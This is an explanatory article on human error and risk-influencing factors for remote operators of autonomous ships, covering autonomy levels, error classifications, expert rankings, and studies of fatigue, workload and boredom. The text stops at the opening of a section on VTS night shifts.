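# Risk-influencing factors and human error in autonomous and remotely operated ships

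## Remote ship operation, human error and risk-influencing factors

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to some degree, operate without human interaction. Few operate entirely without people, and most depend on remote operators, who monitor or control one or more ships from a remote operations centre (ROC), a control room away from the ship that older papers call a shore control centre. A remote operator can misread a screen, react too late or send the wrong command. Conditions such as fatigue, the number of ships to watch, the quality of the camera picture and the time left to act affect how likely these errors are. Risk analysts call these conditions risk-influencing factors and study which ones matter, how they affect one another and how much each changes the chance of an error.

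### A watch on shore

An operator might come on duty at midnight to look after three small cargo ships. The watch starts with a handover covering the ships' positions, the weather, the traffic and any equipment that has been malfunctioning. The operator needs this information to build situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next.

Usually, the ships steer themselves and little happens. In *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, Krogness describes a set-up from the SEAMLESS research project in which the screens show only the most critical information during normal operation, so that one crew can follow several ships at once. An earlier European project, MUNIN, had planned for six ships per operator, according to Ramos, Utne and Mosleh (2018) in *On factors affecting autonomous ships operators performance in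 a Shore Control Center*.

At twenty to three an alarm sounds. One ship has detected a fishing boat on a crossing course and cannot find a safe way round it. The screens switch to a full view of that ship. The operator finds the boat on radar and camera, works out which vessel has to give way and judges the available time, which analysts define as the time between the appearance of a hazard and the moment when it can no longer be avoided. The operator decides to step in. This change from automated control to control by the remote operator is called the takeover. The operator now steers manually over a data link, orders a turn to starboard, reduces speed, watches the ship respond and holds the new course until the fishing boat is clear, then hands back to the automation. If a second ship runs into trouble meanwhile, another shore crew takes responsibility for it.

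A failure is worse when the automation does not detect it, because no alarm sounds. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* that the operator must then also notice the failure. Detected and undetected failures can both lead to a late takeover, but a better alarm would help only with detected ones.

### Degrees of autonomy, and who is steering

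The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sorted autonomous ships into four degrees when it reviewed its treaties for gaps. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* gives them as follows:

- Degree one: a ship with automated processes and decision support. Seafarers on board operate it and stand ready to take control when something runs unsupervised.
- Degree two: a ship that people control from another location, with seafarers on board who can take over.
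- Degree three: a ship that people control from another location, with no seafarers on board.
- Degree four: a fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

IMO described the numbered degrees as non-hierarchical and noted that a ship may operate at more than one of them during a single voyage. The degrees also fit the midnight watch poorly, because a ship that steers itself while someone on shore monitors it resembles degree four until the alarm and degree three afterwards. The safety code for such ships in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) instead defines "modes of operation", which can change between phases of a voyage.

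The distinction between supervising a ship and controlling it is more useful for studying human error. Cheng and colleagues explain that on a conventional ship with an autopilot, the officer stays in the control loop, holding authority while the machine executes commands. On an autonomous ship, the system holds authority and the human monitors it from the supervisory loop. A takeover moves the person from the supervisory loop to the control loop, often at short notice and as a situation develops. A supervisor may miss a problem, whereas a controller may see it and still turn the wrong way.

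### Which ships have remote operators

The number of crewless or remotely operated ships was still limited in May 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Those in operation are mostly small and carry no cargo. Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre uncrewed vessel, maps and inspects the seabed. Haagensen (2026), an executive at Ocean Infinity, reports in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* that the company oversees several uncrewed coastal surveillance vessels in the Middle East from one control centre and supports survey ships with reduced crews from shore. In September, OMS Group, another survey company, opened a centre in Singapore staffed with certified master mariners, according to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026).

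Cargo shipping lags behind. Krogness reports that the electric ship Marit, built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, still had two people on board in July 2026 while it awaited final approval. *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (MarineLink, 2026) describes a concept study for very large ore carriers in which the crew would leave the bridge empty only in low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage. Expectations have fallen accordingly. In 2018, Ramos and colleagues reported that the container ship Yara Birkeland should be capable of fully autonomous operation from 2020. In *MASS Momentum* (2026), Kei, a vice president of the classification society ABS, sees the industry's attention moving from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. With so few of these ships in service, there is hardly any accident record to learn from, so researchers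 rely on expert judgement and simulators.

### What counts as an error

Most safety researchers define human error as the failure of a planned action to achieve what the person wanted. The psychologist James Reason's classification of unsafe acts, now standard, divides them into slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. In a slip, the operator has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, for example by sending a command meant for one ship to another. In a lapse, the operator forgets a step, such as resuming a check on a ferry after breaking off to answer a call. In a mistake, the operator acts as intended but the plan is bad, for example holding course in the belief that the other vessel will give way. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, such as muting an alarm that the procedures say must stay on. Violations need not be intended to cause harm, and many analysts treat them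 separately from errors.

A human error probability (HEP) is the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions. If operators miss the deadline for a takeover in 3 of 100 comparable trials, the estimate is 0.03. This estimate is hard to interpret without the conditions, because the same operators might fail in 15 of 100 trials if they had half the time or a different interface.

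Ramos and colleagues describe performance-shaping factors (PSFs), which some methods call performance-influencing factors, as conditions that raise or lower human performance relative to a baseline. Human reliability analysis (HRA) methods use PSFs to estimate error probabilities. Considering PSFs also shifts some attention away from blame, because analysts ask why an operator could fail as well as what the operator did.

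A risk-influencing factor (RIF) is a broader concept that covers any condition of people, technology, organisation or environment that changes the likelihood or consequences of an accident. The term developed in risk analysis for the Norwegian offshore oil and gas industry. Per Hokstad and colleagues at the research institute SINTEF used it in 2001 in a model of helicopter transport to North Sea platforms, and the BORA project later applied it to oil and gas leaks on the platforms. Offshore analysts needed a term that could cover a worn valve, a poor maintenance routine and an inexperienced technician in one model, and ship researchers have the same need.

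Fog illustrates the difference between a risk-influencing factor and a performance-shaping factor. It degrades the image from a ship's camera, and the software that searches the image for obstacles may miss a small boat. The automation then holds its course and the risk of collision rises, although no human performance is involved yet. Here fog is a risk-influencing factor acting through equipment. Fog also obscures the operator's view on the screen, so the operator takes longer to recognise the boat. It is now a performance-shaping factor too, because it affects how a person performs a task. An analysis of the operator alone would include the slow recognition but omit the software's missed detection, which adding more operators would do little to prevent.

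Whether something counts as a performance-shaping factor therefore depends on whose task is under study. Ramos and colleagues cite an example from earlier work: a tired maintenance worker returns a broken pump to service, and an operator later has to cope with it. Fatigue affected the worker's repair, while the broken pump affects the operator's performance. For the ship as a whole, both are risk-influencing factors.

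### Three meanings of "interaction"

Papers in this field often report that factors "interact", and they mean at least three different things by it.

One factor may cause another. An operator with five ships instead of two has more information on the screens, and enough simultaneous alarms also raise stress. The influence runs from the number of ships to the information load to the stress. Reducing the number of ships should therefore reduce stress, whereas a relaxation course for the operator would not change the number of ships.

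Two factors may share a cause. For example, a storm weakens the satellite link and also makes the ship harder to hold on course, so poor links and difficult steering would appear together in voyage records even though neither causes the other. A better antenna would improve the link but would not make steering easier. A model with an arrow from link quality to steering difficulty would wrongly predict that the antenna would improve both.

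One factor may also change the size of another's effect, which statisticians call moderation. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, boredom alone had no significant effect on takeover performance, but boredom combined with available time did. Suppose that bored and alert operators both fail in 2 out of 100 takeovers when they have plenty of time, but that when time is short, alert operators fail in 10 and bored operators in 20. Boredom then adds 10 failures per 100 takeovers, but only when time is short. Boredom does not cause the shortage of time, and the two need not have a common cause. An experimenter can assign them independently, so that they are uncorrelated, and still find the effect.

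The three meanings require different evidence. Researchers cannot tell from a correlation alone whether one factor causes the other or both have a common cause. To find out, they have to change one factor and see whether the other changes, or have good independent grounds for believing which one influences the other. Testing for moderation requires data on errors under several combinations of conditions, and so far little such data exists for ships.

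### Does human error cause 75 to 96 per cent of accidents?

Much of the case for autonomous ships starts from the percentage of accidents attributed to human error. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025), for example, states that human error is the leading contributor to most maritime incidents and that autonomy should therefore reduce accidents significantly.

The figures for human error in casualties predate autonomous and remotely operated ships. The Maritime Transportation Research Board (1976), a US advisory body, wrote in the preface to a report that at least 80 per cent of casualties "are related to human error". At least one later source misidentifies the board as British and reports human error as the cause of these casualties. The range of 75 to 96 per cent goes back to the US Coast Guard in 1995, which also described human error as contributing to casualties.

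Such ranges combine counts of different things. *Human Error in Shipping* collects several: 62 per cent of claims in a 15-year study by a British shipping insurer, 79 per cent of groundings of towing vessels, 84 to 88 per cent of tanker accidents, 89 to 96 per cent of collisions, and 96 of 100 casualties in a Dutch study. The range of 75 to 96 per cent looks much more like the spread between accident types and samples than a margin of error around one worldwide average. Collisions are at the top, where one would expect steering decisions to play a part.

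In *Searching for the Origins of the Myth* (2021), the maritime safety researcher Krzysztof Wróbel looked for the source of the 80 per cent figure and concluded that authors had been repeating it on weak foundations. More recent data from the European Maritime Safety Agency, cited in *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026), give a lower figure. Of the casualties and incidents investigated in the EU and the wider European Economic Area from 2015 to 2024, 54.2 per cent involved at least one human action as an accident event. The agency counts human actions within the chain of events, and a count that also included poor training or bad procedures would be higher. The lower figure therefore does not show that seafarers have improved.

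Even a perfect measurement of the share of accidents caused by human error would not show how many accidents autonomy would prevent, because it leaves out the accidents that crews averted. A fire that an engineer puts out in its first minute, for example, seldom appears in the casualty statistics.

In another invented example, a fleet has 100 accidents a year, 80 of them involving human error. Automation prevents 60 of the 80. But the old crews also dealt with 200 faults a year before any of them caused an accident. The shore team and its automation catch only 170 of these, and the other 30 lead to accidents. Late takeovers and other new errors add 10 more. The total is 100 − 60 + 30 + 10 = 80, a fifth fewer than before. If the shore team and its automation catch only 140 of the faults, the total rises to 110, more than before automation. Human error was involved in 80 per cent of the original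 accidents in both cases, so that share alone does not show whether automation will make the fleet safer.

Removing the crew does not remove everyone whose errors contribute to accidents. Researchers at UPV/EHU, the University of the Basque Country, include shore staff, inspectors and shipping company personnel in this group, and an autonomous ship adds programmers and remote operators. PWSRCAC's *role of human factors in vessel oil spills*, an Alaskan review, found published studies suggesting that new technology does not necessarily make human-caused accidents less likely. The accidents that remain may also do more damage because, as *Risk-Informed Path Planning* notes, an uncrewed ship has nobody on board to contain a fire or flood.

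## Which factors researchers list, and which they rank highest

To model the errors of remote operators, analysts first need a list of the conditions that might cause them, from screen brightness to the shipowner's budget. The model will leave out any factor that isn't on the list, so choosing the factors matters as much as the mathematics.

### Where the lists come from

Researchers build their lists from published papers, accident reports and expert opinion. *Hazard identification and risk analysis of maritime autonomous surface ships* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 papers, 23 of which analysed the risks of a MASS as a whole system. Of those 23, 19 used expert opinion, 15 used earlier literature and 10 used records from conventional ships. Only one, published in 2022, used experimental data.

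Researchers typically go through papers and accident reports, list every condition that seems to have contributed, merge the duplicates and then ask experts what to remove or add. One team in the review started with the common risk factors of conventional ships and adapted them for autonomous ships through brainstorming and the Delphi method, which collects expert judgement through structured questionnaires.

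All of this material has gaps. Accident reports mostly describe ships with crews, and Tao and colleagues suspect that researchers overlook software failures partly because the historical records often omit them. Experts can imagine new kinds of failure, but few have run a crewless ship. Literature reviews carry over the choices of earlier authors. Two of the 23 studies relied on literature alone, and both built on the same earlier model of a remotely controlled ship's control structure.

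### Four factors that recur ashore

Ramos and colleagues reviewed the literature on operators in remote operations centres and found four recurring factors: information overload, situation awareness, skill degradation and boredom.

More information helps an operator up to a point, after which performance falls rapidly. Monitoring several ships, or even just one, can push an operator past that point. An officer on a bridge sees the waves and feels the hull slam, but an operator ashore needs this information as data, in addition to the radar and charts. Removing data to prevent overload may therefore harm situation awareness.

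Situation awareness can fail at any of its stages. The operator may not detect another vessel, may detect it but misjudge whether the courses cross, or may wrongly predict what happens next. Ramos and colleagues cite an aviation study in which 76 per cent of pilots' situation awareness errors involved a failure to perceive needed information. Sometimes the system had not provided the information or had presented it unclearly, so more attentive pilots would not have solved the problem.

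Skill degradation is the loss of a skill through disuse. An operator whose ships steer themselves gets little practice in steering, yet needs the skill when the automation fails. Operators who switch between different ships in a mixed fleet may also forget how each one handles. Much of the researchers' concern about boredom comes from aviation, where 92 per cent of drone operators in one study reported moderate to total boredom.

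Authors also expect seasickness, sleep deprivation and fatigue to be less of a problem ashore, though only seasickness disappears completely. In a survey of Australian seafarers, 31 per cent of ships' pilots slept less than four hours a day when on duty. A control centre can offer longer rest, so sleep should improve, but someone who starts a watch at midnight can still be tired.

Operators ashore also lose the information that a ship's motion provides. *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* (Lynch, 2025) describes "ship sense", the knowledge that navigators gain from feeling the ship move and seeing its surroundings. Sounds from the rudder and propellers can also help a crew diagnose a fault. A list that includes motion only as a cause of seasickness would omit this disadvantage of working ashore.

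### Rules for a usable list

Ramos and colleagues caution that analysts cannot use the factors from their review directly in a human reliability analysis, because some overlap and others are hard to observe. There is also no standard list. SPAR-H, a method from the nuclear industry, has eight performance-shaping factors, while another method, Phoenix, has nine groups of them. A factor that works for a nuclear control room may not suit a remote operations centre.

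However, the review collects guidelines for listing factors, several of them from the reliability researchers Groth and Mosleh. A factor should act directly on the person doing the task, so a maintenance worker's fatigue does not belong on the operator's list, but the pump that the worker failed to repair does. Factors should also have separate definitions, so that no condition counts under two headings.

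Factor names should be neutral, such as "training" rather than "inadequate training", so that an analyst can record good conditions as well as bad ones. "Information overload", "skill degradation" and "boredom" therefore need new names, such as "information load", "skill" and "alertness". "Situation awareness" is already neutral, but reliability methods generally leave it off their lists because they treat it as something affected by other factors, such as training, attention and the interface.

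Finally, each factor that analysts cannot observe directly needs indicators that they can observe. For fatigue, an analyst can record how long an operator has been awake.

Fatigue is a fairly good factor to list because it affects the operator and has usable indicators, though the word covers only the bad end of the scale. If the list also includes sleep deprivation, a separate penalty for each would count the same lost sleep twice, since lost sleep causes errors largely by making the operator tired. Hours of sleep would work better as an indicator of fatigue.

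"Fitness for duty" is neutral and concerns the operator, but it is too broad. Analysts might give the same poor rating to an operator with a fever and to one who has watched an empty sea for five hours, even though the sick operator needs to go home and the other may only need something to do.

"Stress" is the least clearly defined of the three. It can mean the pressure of a situation or the operator's reaction to it. In the SPAR-H method, several alarms that sound unexpectedly at the same time raise the stress rating to "high", so the rating partly covers information overload. SPAR-H also lists fatigue and boredom under both stress and fitness for duty.

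SPAR-H analysts multiply a baseline human error probability by a number for each adverse factor, so this overlap can lead them to count one cause twice. Suppose that rested operators fail in 1 of 100 takeovers and tired operators in 2. An analyst doubles the baseline because the operator is unfit for duty, then doubles it again because the operator is under stress, citing the same tiredness as evidence both times. The estimate is now 4 in 100, twice the true figure. A roster that keeps operators rested would then appear to prevent three failures in every 100 takeovers, when it would prevent only one.

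Groth and Mosleh note that an expert can allow for such an overlap mentally. In a model, a modeller has to remove it or represent it explicitly. Factors with separate definitions can still influence each other. For example, boredom reduces attention, and poor attention harms situation awareness, so a modeller can draw arrows between these three. An arrow from "fitness for duty" to "stress" would not resolve their overlap, because both definitions include fatigue.

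### What 62 papers cover

Tao and colleagues searched for papers from January 2010 to November 2022 and narrowed 992 results to 62. They gave each factor one point for every paper that examined it. This produced 40 factors in four groups. Many papers fall into more than one group.

| Group | Papers | Factors examined most often | Factors examined least often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 37 | Situation awareness (22), condition of operators (16), experience and training (15) | Manning (2), humanitarianism (3) |
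| Ship | 23 | Hardware reliability (23), hardware maintenance (14), reliability of software and algorithms (13) | Loading, age, structure and similar conditions (4), maintainability (5) |
| Environment | 33 | Natural environment (20), traffic (16), law (14) | Work environment (6), security (10) |
| Technology | 39 | Autonomous perception (29), reliability of information and communication technology (20), cybersecurity (18) | Self-diagnosis (4), positioning (4) |

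These numbers measure how much attention researchers have given each factor, rather than its effect on risk. Manning appears in only two papers, yet monitoring six ships on a night watch would be a different job from monitoring one. Tao and colleagues expect future research to examine more closely the staffing of control centres and the management, training and procedures of their operators.

They also find that researchers have studied the reliability and maintenance of software less than those of hardware, and have paid too little attention to testing either before a ship enters service. Few have examined how equipment ashore affects safety at sea. Fourteen papers discuss redundancy (backup systems), but none works out how much a ship needs. Papers often describe weather and traffic in words without estimating their effect.

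The "human" group includes management, interface design and defects that developers leave in hardware or software, so a programmer's mistake made years before a voyage counts as a human factor. Tao and colleagues see expert opinion shifting from operators' failings towards design defects, especially for ships with more autonomy.

The list is a useful overview of the literature, but using it as a set of inputs for an error model would break the rule against overlap. For example, "experience and training" and "competence of operators" are separate entries, and an operator with poor training would probably score badly on both.

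### Factors between operator and machine

Lynch asked what influences decisions when people and automated systems work together, and reduced 932 search results to 47 articles. Seven factors emerged:

- decision support systems, which help the operator choose what to do
- trust in the automation
- transparency, or how clearly the system shows what it is doing and why
- teams
- the allocation of tasks and roles
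- accountability
- situation awareness

Much of this evidence comes from outside shipping. When Lynch included "maritime" in the search terms, the database Scopus returned two articles and Web of Science returned none. Lynch later revised the list using interviews with seven MASS operators and four other experts, along with several other methods. The final version has eight factors, with "communication" and "mental models" replacing "teams". A mental model is the operator's understanding of how the system works, which the operator uses to predict what it will do next.

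Of these factors, only situation awareness is among the four that recur in the review by Ramos and colleagues. Overload, lost skill and boredom mostly describe the operator, whereas trust and transparency concern the relationship between the operator and the machine. If a ship alters course and the screen doesn't show why, even an alert, well-trained operator has to guess whether to intervene.

Trust is also hard to rate on a scale from poor to good, because an operator with too much trust may stop checking the automation, while one with too little may take over unnecessarily. Lynch therefore recommends designs and training that help operators trust the system appropriately. An analyst would have to rate how well an operator's trust matches the system's reliability, which is much harder than rating whether trust is high.

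Accountability is also hard to fit into a list of factors that act directly on the operator, because companies and regulators partly determine who is responsible for a decision.

### The levels of HFACS

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) makes room for these more distant causes. Shappell and Wiegmann developed it for aviation accidents, starting from James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. In that model, an organisation's defences resemble slices of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in them line up. HFACS sorts the holes into four levels. Suppose that the midnight watch had ended in a collision:

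- Unsafe acts are the errors and violations of the people doing the work. The operator held course in the belief that the fishing boat would give way.
- Preconditions are the circumstances behind the act, including the state of the operator and the equipment. The operator was tired, and the alarm sounded late.
- Unsafe supervision covers failures by those in charge of the work. The shift manager had known about the late alarm for weeks and had done nothing.
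- Organisational influences include budgets, culture and company procedures. The company had cut spending on maintenance.

A maritime version, HFACS-MA, adds a fifth level for external factors such as gaps in legislation. It has 21 categories in all.

HFACS departs from the rule about direct influence because investigators need to find indirect causes as well. To estimate the probability of a late takeover, an analyst needs to know how tired the operator is at the time. An investigator also wants to know why the company put a tired operator in front of a faulty alarm. Many of the category names are negative because the system was made for classifying things that had gone wrong. Some researchers now combine HFACS with analysis of the commands and feedback that pass between operator and ship.

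### Two expert rankings

HFACS does not itself rank its categories. In *On the Influence of Human Factors on Safety of Remotely-Controlled Merchant Vessels*, Wróbel, Gil and Chae (2021) asked 32 experts how strongly each HFACS-MA category affects each category on the level below. The experts had professional or academic experience with autonomous maritime systems. Nineteen were from South Korea and six from Poland.

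Each respondent set 75 sliders, one for every pair of categories on neighbouring levels. The middle of a slider meant no influence, and the two ends meant that one factor fully amplified or fully reduced the other. The sliders had no numbers, so that respondents would not favour round figures. The researchers then converted the positions to a scale from 0 to 100 and ignored the direction, so a strong reducing effect counted the same as an equally strong amplifying one.

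Two categories stood out. One was the condition of operators, meaning their mental and physical state and limitations. Its median influence on knowledge-based mistakes, which people make when they run out of familiar solutions and have to reason through a problem, was 57, the highest of the 75 medians. Its median influence on slips and lapses was 53. The other category was hardware, whose medians across the five kinds of unsafe act ranged from 22 to 32.5.

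The other was failure to correct known problems, where supervisors know about a deficiency but don't fix it. Its median influence was 51.5 on hardware and 49 on the condition of operators. Experts scored supervisors' poor planning of operations much lower, with medians between 17.5 and 29, perhaps because they expected operators to make up for it during the voyage.

Wróbel and colleagues also conclude that the experts gave more weight to the causes of operators' unsafe acts than to the causes of failures further back in the organisation. Their figures support this only weakly, with a median of 36 for all influences on unsafe acts and 40 for the organisation's influence on supervision. Of the factors near the end of the causal chain, the condition of operators is the main one that stands out.

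The experts also disagreed widely. For the influence of operators' condition on unsafe acts, the standard deviations were around 30 points on a 100-point scale. With 32 answers, each average is uncertain by about five points, so the order among the top scores means little. Ranking by mean instead of median moves slips and lapses above knowledge-based mistakes. The gap between the scores for operators' condition and hardware is large enough to take more seriously, at least as a finding about what these experts believed.

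In *A human factor analysis of remote-control failure for maritime autonomous surface ships*, Li and Yuen (2024) drew 31 factors from the literature and expert interviews and grouped them into ten categories under HFACS. They then surveyed specialists in ship operations and automation, selected for their expertise.

Respondents gave their "degree of belief" about each factor. In such surveys, an expert who is unsure can divide an answer between grades, for example 70 per cent "high" and 30 per cent "medium". Li and Yuen combined the answers using a Bayesian network and evidential reasoning, a method for merging uncertain judgements. Adverse mental states and adverse cognitive states ranked as the most threatening categories.

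This fits the high score for the condition of operators in the earlier survey. But "mental" and "cognitive" need precise definitions to count as two findings. Mental fatigue weakens concentration, so an expert thinking of one exhausted operator could easily mark both categories as dangerous.

### Why the rankings differ

Other studies rank different factors highest. *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance* examines a single task and identifies poor coordination between human and computer at the decision-making stage as pivotal. It recommends clearer interfaces. Chang, Kontovas and colleagues ranked hazards for the whole ship. Their ranking, as reported by Tao and colleagues, put encounters with crewed vessels and object detection first, cyber-attacks second and human error third.

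These results can all be correct, because the researchers asked different questions. One panel judged how strongly a problem at one level affects the next, and another judged how threatening a category is. Chang and colleagues based their ranking on failure modes and effects analysis, in which analysts usually consider how likely a failure is, how severe it would be and how easily someone would detect it. A rare failure that sinks a ship could rank high on their list but low on one based only on frequency.

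The "most important factor" can mean the one with the strongest effect when it is present or the one that adds the most failures overall. Suppose that operators normally fail in 2 of every 100 takeovers. Fatigue raises this to 4 and is present in 40 per cent of takeovers, while a badly delayed video link raises it to 20 but is present in only 1 per cent. The delayed link has a much stronger effect when it occurs, but over 10,000 takeovers it adds 18 failures, while fatigue adds 80. Two experts could therefore agree on all these numbers and still rank the factors differently.

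The ranking also depends on how researchers divide up the factors. For example, a panel might share 100 points between three factors, giving 45 to the operator's condition, 35 to the interface and 20 to training. If the researchers had split the operator's condition into fatigue, stress and boredom, the panel might have divided the same 45 points into 20, 15 and 10. The interface would then rank first, even though the panel's views were the same.

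The condition of operators comes near the top in both Wróbel and colleagues' survey and Tao and colleagues' count across 62 papers, but the two results are not independent confirmation that it causes the most errors. The survey is one of the 62 papers, and its respondents were people involved in autonomous-ship projects, who belong to the same small community that writes the papers behind the factor lists.

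## How fatigue, workload and boredom affect a remote operator

The "condition of operators", which experts ranked highly, includes fatigue, overload and boredom. A remedy for one can make another worse. For example, giving a bored operator two more ships might keep them busy but overload them when something goes wrong.

Researchers have mostly measured these states in people other than remote operators, so most of this section is inferred from other work. The evidence on overload comes from students playing a computer game and mariners in a bridge simulator, the evidence on night shifts from people who monitor shipping traffic from shore, and the evidence on falling asleep from accidents on conventional ships. Only Cheng and colleagues came closer to the job, by having participants take over an autonomous ferry. They found that boredom mattered only in combination with available time.

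### Fatigue

The IMO defines fatigue as a reduction in physical and mental capability resulting from physical, mental or emotional exertion. *Investigating an Integrated Sensor Fusion System for Mental Fatigue Assessment* (Monteiro, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists noise, vibration, heat, bad weather and long periods away from home among its causes at sea. A control room removes most of these causes, but remote operators still work night watches.

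A tired operator reacts more slowly, decides less well and tends to accept greater risks. Attention also lapses now and then, and an average response time can hide these lapses. If an operator answers nine alarms in 2 seconds each and a tenth in 20, the average is only 3.8 seconds, even though the slow response may have been to an important alarm.

The simplest way to measure sleepiness is to ask operators to rate their own. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale runs from 1 ("very alert") to 9 (fighting sleep), and the Stanford scale has seven levels. Both depend on the tired person's judgement, which fatigue impairs.

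Using sensors to measure fatigue does not entirely avoid the errors in self-reports. Monteiro and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise mental fatigue from sensor readings in a ship simulator, and it reached up to 100 per cent accuracy for a single person. However, they labelled the training data with each participant's own Karolinska ratings, so the network learned to reproduce how tired people said they were, including any mistakes.

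### Too much work and too little

Workload depends on the person as well as the task. In *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments*, Dybvik, Erichsen and colleagues (2025) treat workload as the effort a person needs to maintain a given level of performance, which varies with their skill, motivation and condition that day. A crossing that an experienced operator handles easily may take all of a novice's attention.

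As the work gets harder, people at first keep up by trying harder. Beyond some point they have no effort to spare, and their attention narrows to one part of the problem. An operator steering round a fishing boat may then fail to hear that another ship has lost its satellite link. With too little work, people become drowsy or their minds wander. Errors therefore increase both when operators are too busy to look at the screen and when they have time to look but don't. An extra alarm might help an operator with too little work, but it would probably make things worse for one with too much.

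The usual questionnaire for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. They normally fill it in after the task, so each rating covers the whole period. An operator who had four quiet hours and five frantic minutes could therefore report a moderate workload without ever having experienced one.

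Researchers can also give the operator a second task, such as switching off a buzzer, and time the response. A slow response suggests that the main task leaves little attention to spare.

### Boredom and passive monitoring

People who watch for rare events get worse at noticing them over time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It often accompanies boredom, but either can occur without the other. Researchers should therefore measure how many signals operators miss as well as asking them how they feel.

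Passive monitoring also weakens situation awareness because the operator isn't steering and so gets no feedback from it. An officer who orders a turn sees how the ship responds and notices if the wind is stronger than expected. After hundreds of uneventful checks, the operator also has little reason to make the next one promptly.

The operator's mental picture goes out of date between checks. A ship travelling at 10 knots covers more than a kilometre in four minutes. An operator who last looked four minutes ago is therefore using old positions to judge whether the ship will collide with a nearby fishing boat. At a takeover, the operator has to rebuild the picture while the available time runs down.

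### What the sensors can detect

Dybvik and colleagues review four kinds of sensor that researchers use alongside questionnaires. For EEG, they refer to two frequency bands of brain activity, theta (4 to 8 cycles per second) and alpha (8 to 12.5).

| Sensor | What it records | Typical change | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiography (ECG) | Heartbeat | Under stress, the heart beats faster and more regularly | Physical effort and excitement also change the heartbeat |
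| Skin conductance | Sweating | Rises with arousal | Fear and enjoyment can look the same |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity at the scalp | Workload raises theta and lowers alpha; fatigue raises both | A rise in theta alone could mean either |
| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Blood oxygen near the surface of the brain | Activation rises with workload up to a limit, then falls | A low reading could mean that the task is easy or that the person has given up |

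The difficulty with fNIRS would matter most in a control centre, where some researchers want systems that monitor operators and adjust the screens to suit their state. If such a system mistook an overwhelmed operator for an idle one, it might show them more information.

### Thirty people playing Tetris

Dybvik and colleagues used all four sensors on 30 people, 27 of them students, while they played Tetris, which requires fast decisions and forward planning but no maritime training. Each participant played three four-minute sessions: an easy one, a hard one, and one that started easy and ended harder than the hard one. Five alarms sounded in each session, and participants had to switch them off as quickly as possible. The best performer would win a gift certificate.

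The game restarted whenever the blocks reached the top. Participants played an average of 1.7 games in the easy session, 4.7 in the rising one and 6.5 in the hard one. Dybvik and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 5.95 for the difference between easy and hard. Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. The reported value is based on comparisons within each person, which can produce very high values. The difference is about 3.3 when measured against the ordinary spread between players, which is still very large.

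Participants rated their stress at 3.2 out of 7 in the easy session and 4.4 in the hard one, also a large effect (r = 0.59). Their ratings of overall workload rose from 3.4 to 4.5 (r = 0.60). But skin conductance did not differ between the sessions, no heart measure differed between easy and hard, and response times to the alarms did not differ either. Two heart measures did shift towards greater stress in the second half of the rising session (partial eta squared = 0.19 and 0.18).

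Overload may still cause physical stress. The prize and the alarms may have kept everyone tense, since participants rated their arousal at 6.4 out of 9 even in the easy session. Dybvik and colleagues would leave both out of a similar experiment. They suggest that the easy session produced pleasant excitement and the hard one distress. The questionnaires fit that explanation, but the heart and skin readings can't confirm it. A monitor relying on those readings alone would hardly have distinguished participants who were coping from those losing a game about every 37 seconds.

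The fNIRS readings partly fit the idea of a limit. Brain activation generally fell as the task became harder, perhaps because participants tired or gave up. When the difficulty stayed the same, activation increased between the first minute and the last, which suggests that continuing the task took more effort over time. However, fNIRS is hard to interpret over periods longer than a minute, because the blood-flow response reaches a ceiling.

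Even the easy session kept people busy, so the experiment compares manageable work with too much work. Its results have little relevance to an operator who has watched an empty sea for hours at night.

### Mariners with and without a lookout

Ronca, Uflaz and colleagues (2023), in *Neurophysiological Assessment of An Innovative Maritime Safety System*, tested 26 mariners in a full bridge simulator. They recreated the approach to the 2008 collision in the Dover Strait between the bulk carrier Wadi Halfa and the cargo ship Scot Isles. The officers on both ships had let their lookouts leave the bridge before the collision. In the simulator, 13 mariners worked alone, and the other 13 had the help of a lookout, the same person each time, who reported every vessel.

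The mariners with a lookout reacted 22.5 per cent faster, and Ronca and colleagues report that their probability of collision was 61.5 per cent lower. Each group had only 13 people, so a few collisions more or less would change the collision figure considerably. Overall performance scores were 74.6 per cent higher with the lookout, but half of the score penalised radio calls, and calling the other ship can be sensible.

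EEG readings indicated lower workload, lower stress and better attention in the group with a lookout, but the NASA-TLX ratings showed no significant difference (p = 0.52). Ronca and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire works poorly for comparing different groups of people. Mariners may rate the same workload differently, and nobody in this experiment rated both conditions.

The lookout also took over part of the work and told the officer where the other ships were. The officers may have reacted faster because they had less to do or because they learned of the other ships sooner. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a lookout helps than that a lower workload prevents collisions. Detection software ashore might provide some of the same help if it detects the other ship.

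### Night shifts ashore

Vessel traffic service (VTS) operators watch ships on screens in a control room ashore, speak to their crews by radio and work shifts around the clock. Their job is the closest existing one to a remote operator's, although they do not steer the ships.

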